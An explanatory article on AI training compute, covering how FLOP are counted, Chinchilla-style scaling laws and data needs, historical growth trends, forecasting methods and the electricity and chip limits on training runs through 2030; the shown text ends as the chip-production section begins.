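# Forecasts of AI training compute and the data needed to use it efficiently

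## What is training compute, and why does more of it call for more data?

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single multiplications or additions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models, chips and data centres, estimates that the largest training run on public record, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Forecasters estimate how much larger training runs can become based on past growth, the supply of chips and electricity, and what developers can pay.

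A forecast of compute is also indirectly a forecast of data. Language models learn from text, and if a developer keeps adding compute without adding text, each addition improves the model less.

### Parameters, tokens and loss

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Tokens are words or fragments of words. A token averages about 0.8 English words, but the ratio depends on the text and on how the developer splits it. The web text used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token. The model's predictions depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. N usually stands for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens.

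Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. Each token is scored by the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it before seeing it, and the loss is the average of these scores over the text. At a loss of 2, the model typically gives the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%. A lower loss is better, but even an ideal model would not reach zero, because text is never fully predictable.

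In pre-training, the model predicts the next token throughout a very large body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model writes answers to problems, a scoring procedure grades them, and the algorithm makes the better answers more likely. Inference means running the model, mainly to serve users after training. Serving users needs the same kind of chips but does not count towards training compute.

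### Counting the operations

When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter multiplies one number and the product joins a running sum. That makes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. It costs about twice as much as the forward pass because, as *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, explains, the algorithm has to compute rates of change for the inputs of each layer as well as for its parameters. The backward pass therefore adds 4 FLOP, and the total training compute C comes to

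C ≈ 6 × N × D.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, applied this count to the model. GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters (usually rounded to 175 billion) and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × 1.746 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took roughly 1,600 times as much compute.

The approximation works well for ordinary models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a detailed count for six models of between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the detailed count was between 1% lower and 10% higher. The main omission is attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones, which takes more compute as the model handles longer text at once. The operation counts of Kaplan and colleagues imply that,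 in a model of standard proportions, attention adds a fraction of the approximate total equal to the text length divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside it). In a model with a width of 4,096, attention would take as much compute as everything else at about 49,000 tokens. GPT-3 trained on stretches of 2,048 tokens, a length at which the omission hardly matters.

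The count has to be adjusted for mixture-of-experts models and for reinforcement learning. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so N has to be the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses this method for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. This gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while using all 400 billion parameters would overstate the compute thirtyfold. For reinforcement learning, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 8 FLOP per parameter for each token the model generates, with 2 for generating the token and 6 for training on it. The total is 10 if a reference model also has to evaluate the text. Because the model generates these tokens itself, this part of training compute can grow without a matching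 supply of human text.

### From chips to FLOP

Developers do not always publish N and D. When they don't, Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) describes a second method, which estimates compute from the hardware and training time.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. The H100, made by Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits) by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the roughly 800,000 Google chips Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 amounted to 2 million H100-equivalents, so a plain chip count can be badly misleading.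 However, H100-equivalents are calculated from chip specifications, and real performance can differ considerably from those.

To turn a cluster into training compute, multiply four numbers:

FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds.

FLOP is the total number of operations, and FLOP/s is the number per second. An H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Utilisation is the share of that peak that goes into useful training operations. The rest is lost while chips wait for data or for one another, or sit idle after failures. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak but slower connections.

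Take 100,000 H100-equivalents, the size that Epoch AI gives for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in September 2024, and run them for 90 days (about 7.78 million seconds) at 35% utilisation:

100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

At that rate, the cluster would match GPT-3's total training compute in about two and a half hours. At 15% utilisation, the 90 days would yield only 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reinforcement learning tends to have even lower utilisation, because generating text keeps the chips less busy than learning from it. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic, however, roughly doubles the chips' peak speed. An outsider who knows the cluster and the dates but not the utilisation or number format can therefore easily misjudge the compute by a factor of two or more. Epoch AI often assumed 10% utilisation for its 2022 dataset, and often had to guess the chip from the year of publication.

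### Four quantities of compute

People use "compute" for at least four things, and a forecast of one is easily taken for a forecast of another.

Annual chip sales are a flow that adds to the world's stock of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the industry had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The stock roughly tripled during that year, which implies annual sales of about 13 million.

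The total number of chips installed worldwide lags behind sales because a delivered chip may wait weeks or months before it runs in a data centre. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if the lag is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two.

A single developer can use only part of this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI rents nearly all of its chips, so the number it owns is a poor guide to the number it uses. The same is true of Google, which owned around 5 million H100-equivalents, including some not yet installed. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used perhaps 1.6 million, because Google also rents chips to outside customers and runs other services on them.

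The FLOP used in one training run is a total over weeks or months. By convention it covers only the run that produced the finished model, mostly because developers seldom report how much compute their experiments use. That run takes a small share of a large developer's compute. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users and the other half for research and development. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of its released models made up only about a tenth of its research and development compute spending in 2024.

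Applying the 90-day calculation above to all 20 million H100-equivalents gives about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the compute used in the largest known training run. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. A developer can grow faster than the world total only by increasing its share of the world's chips, so it cannot do so indefinitely.

### Why extra compute needs both a larger model and more text

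C ≈ 6ND gives the cost of a run and leaves open how to divide the money between N and D. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls predictably as long as the two grow together, and that returns diminish when one grows and the other stays fixed. Hoffmann and colleagues later trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the losses:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The 1.69 is an estimate of the unpredictability of text itself. The second term is a penalty for the model's limited size, and it shrinks only when the model gets larger. The third is a penalty for the limited amount of training text, which shrinks only with more tokens.

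Suppose a developer has trained a model of 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, at a cost of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and now has a hundred times as much compute. The formula gives these results:

| Use of the compute | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.354 | 0.536 | 2.580 |
| All into a larger model | 100 billion | 20 billion | 0.074 | 0.536 | 2.300 |
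| All into more tokens | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 0.354 | 0.148 | 2.192 |
| Ten times as much of each | 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.162 | 0.281 | 2.133 |

The last three rows use the same amount of compute. The developer could have reached the second row's 2.300 with about 12 times the original compute by growing the model and the text together, so putting everything into the model wastes nearly nine-tenths of the compute budget. Putting everything into tokens wastes more than half, since balanced growth reaches 2.192 at about 44 times the original compute.

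These figures are illustrative, because models of 100 billion parameters and runs of 2 trillion tokens lie outside the range of the experiments behind the formula, which stopped at about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues also tested the idea at a larger scale. They trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. The two runs also differed in some training details, including the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, so model size and data may not account for all of the improvement.

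Available compute therefore limits how much data a developer can use efficiently. With C fixed, the product of N and D is fixed too, so training on more tokens means training a smaller model. If the developer in the example had 20 trillion tokens and used them all, the budget would allow a model of only 100 million parameters. The formula puts its loss at about 2.54, barely better than the starting point, which used a hundredth of the compute, so the developer would do better to leave most of the text unused. A common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss at a fixed training budget.

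Available data also limits how much compute a developer can use efficiently. With 20 billion tokens, the data penalty stays at 0.536 and the loss cannot fall below 2.226, however large the model. The 100-billion-parameter model in the table is within 0.074 of that floor, so more compute without more data could lower its loss by no more than that. The balanced run uses the same compute but gets below the floor because it has ten times as much text. The formula assumes that the model trains on each token once, and repeated or machine-written text may loosen the limit. But fresh human text is finite, so a developer with the chips and money for a larger run may still lack enough text to make it worthwhile.

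## How fast has training compute grown, and how is its future forecast?

Since about 2010, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. Before that, it doubled roughly every 20 months, about the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Most forecasts start from these rates, and much of the difference between them comes from how long they assume the faster rate can last.

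### The measured trend

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published the first widely cited measurement of this growth in 2018, in an analysis usually called *AI and Compute*. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported their finding that the compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017. Compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than tenfold a year. But they measured only about 15 systems, which they picked because they were well known and used a lot of compute for their time.

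In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and five colleagues assembled Epoch AI's dataset of 123 milestone systems going back to 1952 and found a much slower trend. Compute doubled every 21.3 months before 2010 and every 5.7 months afterwards. They separated a group of very large systems, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, which initially used about a hundred times as much compute as the rest. Compute for this group doubled about every 10 months.

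That separation helps to explain the gap between the two results. A single trend line that begins with ordinary systems and ends with the first very large ones will rise too steeply. Alex Lyzhov made the opposite mistake in 2021 when he argued that growth had stalled because GPT-3 in 2020 took only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. However, Sevilla and his colleagues used judgement to choose which systems belonged in the very large group, and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold. With 16 systems in the group, they acknowledged that its slower growth could be noise.

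By 2024 Epoch AI had three times as many compute estimates. Training compute for notable models (highly cited, state of the art, historically important or widely used) had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. For frontier models, those among the ten largest at their release, it had grown 5.3-fold a year, slowing to 4.2-fold after about 2018. This may be because developers before 2018 could scale up quickly by using more of the hardware they already had. Runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters. *Summary of Scaling AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also describes slower growth at the start of the 2020s. Epoch AI more recently estimated that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from four to six.

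| Analysis | Models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | About 15 prominent systems, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Milestone systems, 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Regular-scale systems, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Very large systems, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models, 2010–2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1× |
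| Epoch AI, 2024 | Frontier models, 2010–2024 | 5.0 months | 5.3× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Frontier models after 2018 | 5.8 months | 4.2× |

The estimated growth rate of training compute for frontier models after 2018 depends heavily on whether AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master are included. Epoch AI left them out because most of their compute went into simulating games, which gives growth of 4.2-fold a year. Including both lowers the rate to 3.3-fold. Over five years, the higher rate results in more than three times as much training compute as the lower one.

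As a check, Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3, released in May 2020. At fourfold growth a year, the largest model would have taken 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. At fivefold growth, it would have taken 3 × 10²⁵. The estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁵. This is a weak test, because the growth rates came from data that included GPT-4. Someone with only the data available before GPT-3 would have found annual growth of 3.2-fold for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Those rates give a range of about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023. GPT-4 falls well within that range, but the range is almost tenfold after less than three years.

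### Estimates for individual models

In the 2010s, researchers usually published enough detail for others to count a model's training operations directly. For AlexNet, Amodei and Hernandez could compare a direct count (4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP) with an estimate based on two graphics chips running for five or six days at an assumed 33% utilisation (5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP). Few developers of the largest models now disclose that much, so the estimates below vary in reliability. Most of them come from a mid-2025 list by Epoch AI.

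| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Chips and training time |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (2023) | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Hardware details and benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and tokens |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Chips, training time and company statements |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with other models; speculative |
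| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 3's resources, scaled up |

When a developer discloses neither a model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI can sometimes estimate its training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, its analysts fit a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute they know. They use each curve to estimate the compute that matches the model's score, then take the median across benchmarks. When they tested this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP against a true value of 1.0 × 10²⁴. They do not use it for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because these use extra compute to work through a problem before answering, which can raise their scores without any more training.

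The Grok 4 estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP matters most here because it is the current record. Epoch AI estimated that training took 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew about Grok 3 and assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. It warns of significant uncertainty because xAI's public statements are often vague. Each chip would have to average about 57% of its 16-bit peak to reach the estimated total in that time, whereas Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for pre-training on similar chips. Either xAI did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic or the estimate is somewhat high. At 35% of the 16-bit peak, the same hours would yield about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

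A new flagship model can use less training compute than its predecessor even while the record for the largest training run keeps rising. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. By that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

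Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a way to improve performance with less training compute. Developers had typically used a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. New methods for reasoning models, which appeared around September 2024, made post-training so effective that a developer could match earlier performance with perhaps a tenth of the pre-training compute. Applying these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Epoch AI expected training compute to start growing again once developers had scaled up post-training, because post-training can expand quickly within a compute budget only until it takes up a large share of it.

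GPT-5's training compute is much less clear, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knows the figure for GPT-4.5 either. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times GPT-4's compute. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow puts it at ten times GPT-4's in pre-training alone. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI guesses that GPT-4.5 cost nearly as much to train as Grok 4, which is hard to reconcile with its listed figure for GPT-4.5, an eighth of Grok 4's compute.

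There is even less evidence about the training compute of the closed models of 2026. None of the work listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* up to November 2026 estimates it for any of these models. As a rough calculation, a tenth of the chips OpenAI was using in December 2025 would deliver about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP if they ran for 90 days at 35% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. Informal guesses of around 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest 2026 models come from calculations like this. They estimate how much compute a developer's hardware could have delivered, which is weak evidence of how much the developer used to train a model.

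### Extrapolating the trend

The simplest forecast multiplies the latest record for training compute by the same factor every year. Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, fourfold annual growth gives about 2.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the start of 2030, and fivefold growth gives 7 × 10²⁹. The lower figure is close to the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI judged feasible by then in a separate study of chip and power supply.

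Extrapolating past growth needs very little information, and it works as long as the causes of that growth continue. But its accuracy depends on the growth rate used. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser extended OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling forward and got more than 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model at the end of 2021. Epoch AI's fitted trend for very large systems was then at about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a hundredth of that. Extended to July 2025, the 3.4-month doubling would have given about 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 900 times the estimate for Grok 4. Amodei and Hernandez had themselves cautioned that past trends cannot show how long a trend will last, though they thought it a mistake to be confident that this one would soon stop.

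### Multiplying spending by price-performance

A forecaster can also break compute into its causes and project each one:

training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar.

In her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) model and in what year a developer could have that much. According to Epoch AI's explanation of the report, she treated compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress. To forecast how much compute would be available, she separately projected what developers would be willing to spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. She also accounted for algorithmic progress, which lets a developer get the same result from fewer operations.

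Because of that last factor, Cotra's totals are in "effective compute" and are not comparable with the FLOP counts above. The same is true of a forecast by CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, that effective compute could reach about a million times the amount used to train GPT-4. Part of that increase would come from better algorithms rather than from more computation.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a more recent version of the decomposition, multiplying the cost of the hardware in the largest training cluster by its FLOP/s per dollar and the length of the run. Investment in that hardware has grown about threefold a year. In the median scenario, total compute grows 4.6-fold a year, so better hardware and longer runs together must account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. In that scenario, the largest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030.

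In the same forecast, investment stalls at $30 billion if AI progress disappoints and reaches about $1 trillion if investors come to expect widespread automation soon. Compute is proportional to investment, so the largest training run of 2030 would use about a seventh of the median compute in the first scenario and five times the median in the second. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also attributes most of the growth in compute since 2010 to higher spending. Such a forecast therefore depends mostly on how much money developers are expected to commit.

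The decomposition is still useful because it shows what each future level of compute would require. Epoch AI's analysts lowered their initial investment figures after adding up the electricity that all the projected runs would need in 2030 and finding it unreasonably high. Extrapolating FLOP alone would have given them no reason to do so. But the median path still takes its growth rates from the past, so it isn't independent evidence that the trend will continue.

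### Asking when the trend becomes unaffordable

When training compute grows faster than its unit cost falls, spending must rise, and eventually nobody can afford it. Carey (2018) used this limit in *Interpreting AI compute trends* to estimate how long the trend OpenAI reported could last.

He assumed that compute doubled every 3.5 months, the figure OpenAI had first published, and so grew about tenfold a year. The price of a given amount of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so he calculated that the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (His footnotes invert one of the rates. The correct figure is 1.05 to 1.3 years, which brings his dates forward by three to six months.) He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and supposed that the United States government might spend at most 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, on one experiment.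 That is a 20,000-fold increase, which the trend would reach in five to six years. A technology company with $20 billion to spend would reach its limit after about four years. Specialised chips that made computation a thousand times cheaper would extend the trend by another three or four years. On these assumptions, the trend had to end between 3.5 and 10 years after mid-2018.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, made a similar argument with cloud prices. At Google's rates, a quadrillion operations per second sustained for a day (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) cost about $450, and training GPT-3 would have cost at least $1.65 million. If training compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, a single run would cost more than the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. Falling prices would delay the GDP date only to November 2026 if the compute that a dollar buys doubled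 every four years, or to May 2027 if it doubled every two. They expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest.

Compute grows so fast that raising the spending ceiling hardly changes the date when growth would reach it. At a 3.4-month doubling time, a budget ten times as large lasts only another 11 months. The argument's main strength is that it doesn't require a precise estimate of the ceiling.

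However, the argument gives only a latest possible date for the trend to end. Carey said it could end sooner, and it did. GPT-3, released two years after he wrote, used less than a fifth of the compute on the trend line and cost a few million dollars to train. Nobody had come near a ceiling of $20 billion. The argument also doesn't show what happens after a trend breaks. Lohn and Musser expected AI progress to depend less on raw compute and more on better algorithms and specialised applications. Compute growth slowed from its tenfold-a-year pace, but it averaged about 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

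### A projection that combines the two rates

Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla combined extrapolation with the affordability argument in a 2022 projection for Epoch AI. They assumed that compute would keep doubling about every six months for a while and then gradually return to the pace of Moore's law.

They first estimated the two growth rates, which are values of g in C(t) = C(0) × e^(gt). A doubling every 6 months corresponds to g = 1.39 a year, and a doubling every 20 months to g = 0.42. They estimated the fast rate by fitting a line to the models released after 2010. The data from before 2010 were too sparse to estimate the slow rate precisely, so they averaged their estimate of it with the 20-month figure.

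The next step was to decide when the slow rate takes over. Besiroglu and his colleagues repeated Carey's calculation with the six-month doubling time and got three scenarios:

- Computation takes 12 years to become ten times cheaper, and specialised hardware adds very little. The fast trend lasts about 8 more years, to 2030. They gave this a weight of 0.75.
- Computation takes 7 years to become ten times cheaper, and specialised hardware extends the trend by 3 years. It lasts about 12 years, to 2034. The weight is 0.20.
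- Computation takes 4 years to become ten times cheaper, and specialised hardware extends the trend by 6 years. It lasts about 18 years, to 2040. The weight is 0.05.

The weights are the researchers' best guesses. Each scenario is a spread of possible dates around the figure given, and the weighted mixture of the three is the researchers' probability distribution for the "reversion date" R.

A weight function w then blends the two growth rates over time:

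g* = g_fast^w × g_slow^(1−w), with w(t) = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2(R − 2022)²)).

In 2022 w equals 1 and only the fast rate counts. As t moves past R, w falls towards zero. With a reversion date of 2030 and the round values of g above, growth slows like this:

| Year | Weight on the fast rate | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.00 | 4.0× |
| 2025 | 0.93 | 3.6× |
| 2030 | 0.61 | 2.4× |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 1.8× |
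| 2040 | 0.08 | 1.6× |

According to the text, w is one half at the reversion date, but the printed formula gives 0.61 then and doesn't reach one half until about a year and a half later. Growth in the published results also slows less than the formula suggests. The median still doubles about every 14 months in the 2070s, long after growth should have fallen to the slow rate. These discrepancies matter little for 2025 but more for the distant decades.

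Finally, the researchers simulated 10,000 paths. For each one they re-estimated both growth rates from a random resample of the models and drew a reversion date from the mixture. The results for the largest model in each year were:

| Year | Lower end (FLOP) | Median (FLOP) | Upper end (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10^25.33 | 10^25.90 | 10^26.14 |
| 2030 | 10^26.71 | 10^28.67 | 10^29.47 |
| 2040 | 10^29.27 | 10^32.42 | 10^34.71 |
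| 2050 | 10^31.78 | 10^35.26 | 10^38.86 |

The median is about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 2025 and about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP for 2030. The table doesn't label its intervals, but they are presumably 95% intervals, like the ones the researchers give for dates. The upper end of the 2030 interval is nearly 600 times the lower end.

Besiroglu and his colleagues call these figures "projections, not predictions". They extrapolated 70 years of trends and did not offer the result as their best overall guess. They thought Moore's law might well break down within a few decades, in which case compute would grow more slowly than projected.

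### Testing it against 2025

So far the projection has been too low. xAI trained Grok 4 with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 3.6 times the upper end of the 2025 interval and more than six times the median. Grok 3, released five months earlier, also used more than three times the upper end.

Some of this could be an artefact of the table giving only a year, because compute was growing so fast that the month matters. If the 2025 row refers to 1 January, the upper end would have risen to roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July, when Grok 4 came out. That is close to the lower estimate for Grok 4 of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is based on 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. Timing explains Grok 3 less well, because it came out in February and Epoch AI classes its compute estimate as high-precision.

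The more likely fault is that the interval was too narrow. It allows for uncertainty in the growth rates and the reversion date, but the description of the simulations mentions no allowance for one developer running well ahead of the trend or for errors in the compute estimates, and both are common. AlphaGo Zero had also been well ahead of the trend. If the 2025 interval really covered 95% of the possibilities, a result above it had only about a 2.5% chance. A good forecaster can miss once, but a miss is much more likely if the interval was too narrow.

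Grok 4 is not enough to show that compute is growing faster than the researchers assumed. A high value in one year can also occur because the projection started too low or because one company built an exceptionally large cluster early. Other large models of 2025 were closer to the projection. The estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5 is slightly below the median, and Claude Opus 4 is at about the upper end of the projected range. Grok 3 is hardly independent evidence, since the same company trained both Grok models and the estimate for one is based on the other.

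The 2025 result also cannot test the most distinctive part of the projection, the return to Moore's law, because even in the earliest scenario the fast rate still has 93% of the weight in 2025.

The 2030 figures will be a better test. The lower end of the 2030 interval, 10^26.71 FLOP, is almost exactly the estimate for Grok 4, so compute reached it five years early. Record training compute would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year from Grok 4 to reach the median by mid-2030, far slower than it has grown since 2010, and 3.6-fold a year to reach the upper end. If it keeps growing fourfold a year, it will exceed the interval again.

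## How much compute can chip factories, power grids and data centres supply?

If training compute grows fourfold a year from Grok 4's level, the largest training run will use about 2.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the start of 2030. Such a run would need the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips and several gigawatts of electricity. In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a run electricity, chip production, data and communication delays would each allow by 2030. It concluded that about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would probably run short first. Two years of chip sales and data-centre construction now allow a partial check of these estimates.

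### Electricity for one run

The estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Servers, networking and cooling bring the total to about 1,700 watts per chip, so the cluster needed about 27 MW.

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected its power demand to grow far less. Chips had been gaining about 28% a year in operations per watt, which makes a factor of 4 by 2030. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic gives another factor of 2. Training runs had also been getting about 20% longer every year, and a run that lasts three times as long needs only a third of the power at any moment. The result is

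27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW.

The last factor is a longer run, which lowers the power needed but not the total energy. Llama 3.1 took 72 days to train, while the 2030 run would take about seven months. Finishing it in 72 days would require about 17 GW. Epoch AI and EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, later jointly estimated that the largest run of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW. For comparison, all US data centres together used about 20 GW on average in 2024, and a very large aluminium smelter needs about 1 GW.

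Epoch AI thought that single campuses of 1 to 5 GW were likely by 2030, enough for runs of 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At the low end, Amazon had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its campus in Pennsylvania. At the high end, Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a site that might reach 5 GW. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that there were places for a 1 GW data centre but that finding one for 5 GW would be hard. Even a 5 GW campus would need more than 300 days for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

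A developer could also split the run between sites on different parts of the grid. To estimate how much power this might provide, Epoch AI started with the capacity of all US data centres, about 40 GW, and assumed it would grow 15% a year to about 90 GW in 2030. Websites, cloud services and other uses would take about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of that and use 80% of its share, about 8 GW, for one run.

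This is a little more than the 6 GW required, but small changes in the inputs could change the figure a lot, because it depends on a small difference between two large numbers. If data-centre capacity grew by 10% a year, the same calculation would give 11 GW for AI and about 3 GW for the training run. At 20%, it would give nearly 60 GW and about 15 GW. After also allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs, the analysts gave a range of 2 to 45 GW, or 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

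A large training run can be split between distant data centres, and the volume of data they exchange limits its size more than the distance does. The sites work on separate pieces of text and exchange their results only after each batch. On an 11,000 km fibre loop linking the main US data centres, travel time takes up about 110 milliseconds of each exchange, which allows some 240 million batches in 300 days. At 60 million tokens per batch, that would be enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. With a single 2024 network switch, however, each exchange for a model of 16 trillion parameters would take about 5 seconds, and the largest feasible run would be only 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. With many switches per link and the improvements Epoch AI expected by 2030, the limit rises to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. More fibre is also cheap compared with the chips.

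Developers could pay for new power stations too. An H100 cost about $30,000, and building and running its share of a gas plant would add up to $6,000, or 20%. By 2030 that share would be closer to 40%, because chips were getting cheaper faster than they were getting more energy-efficient. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, but expanding the grid takes longer. New transmission lines take about ten years, the average wait to connect a power station had reached five, and transformers can take two years to arrive. Other grid users may also object. Two utilities tried to hold Amazon's Pennsylvania campus to 300 MW, arguing that it avoided its share of grid costs by buying directly from the plant. Epoch AI therefore assumed no more power than utilities and independent analysts were already forecasting. If developers found a way around the grid delays, its estimate of the power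 limit would be too low.

### Chip production

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which keeps the processor supplied with data. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the processors and mounts them next to the memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Packaging and HBM were scarce in 2024, but processors weren't, because the 2 million H100s expected that year would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for chips of that generation.

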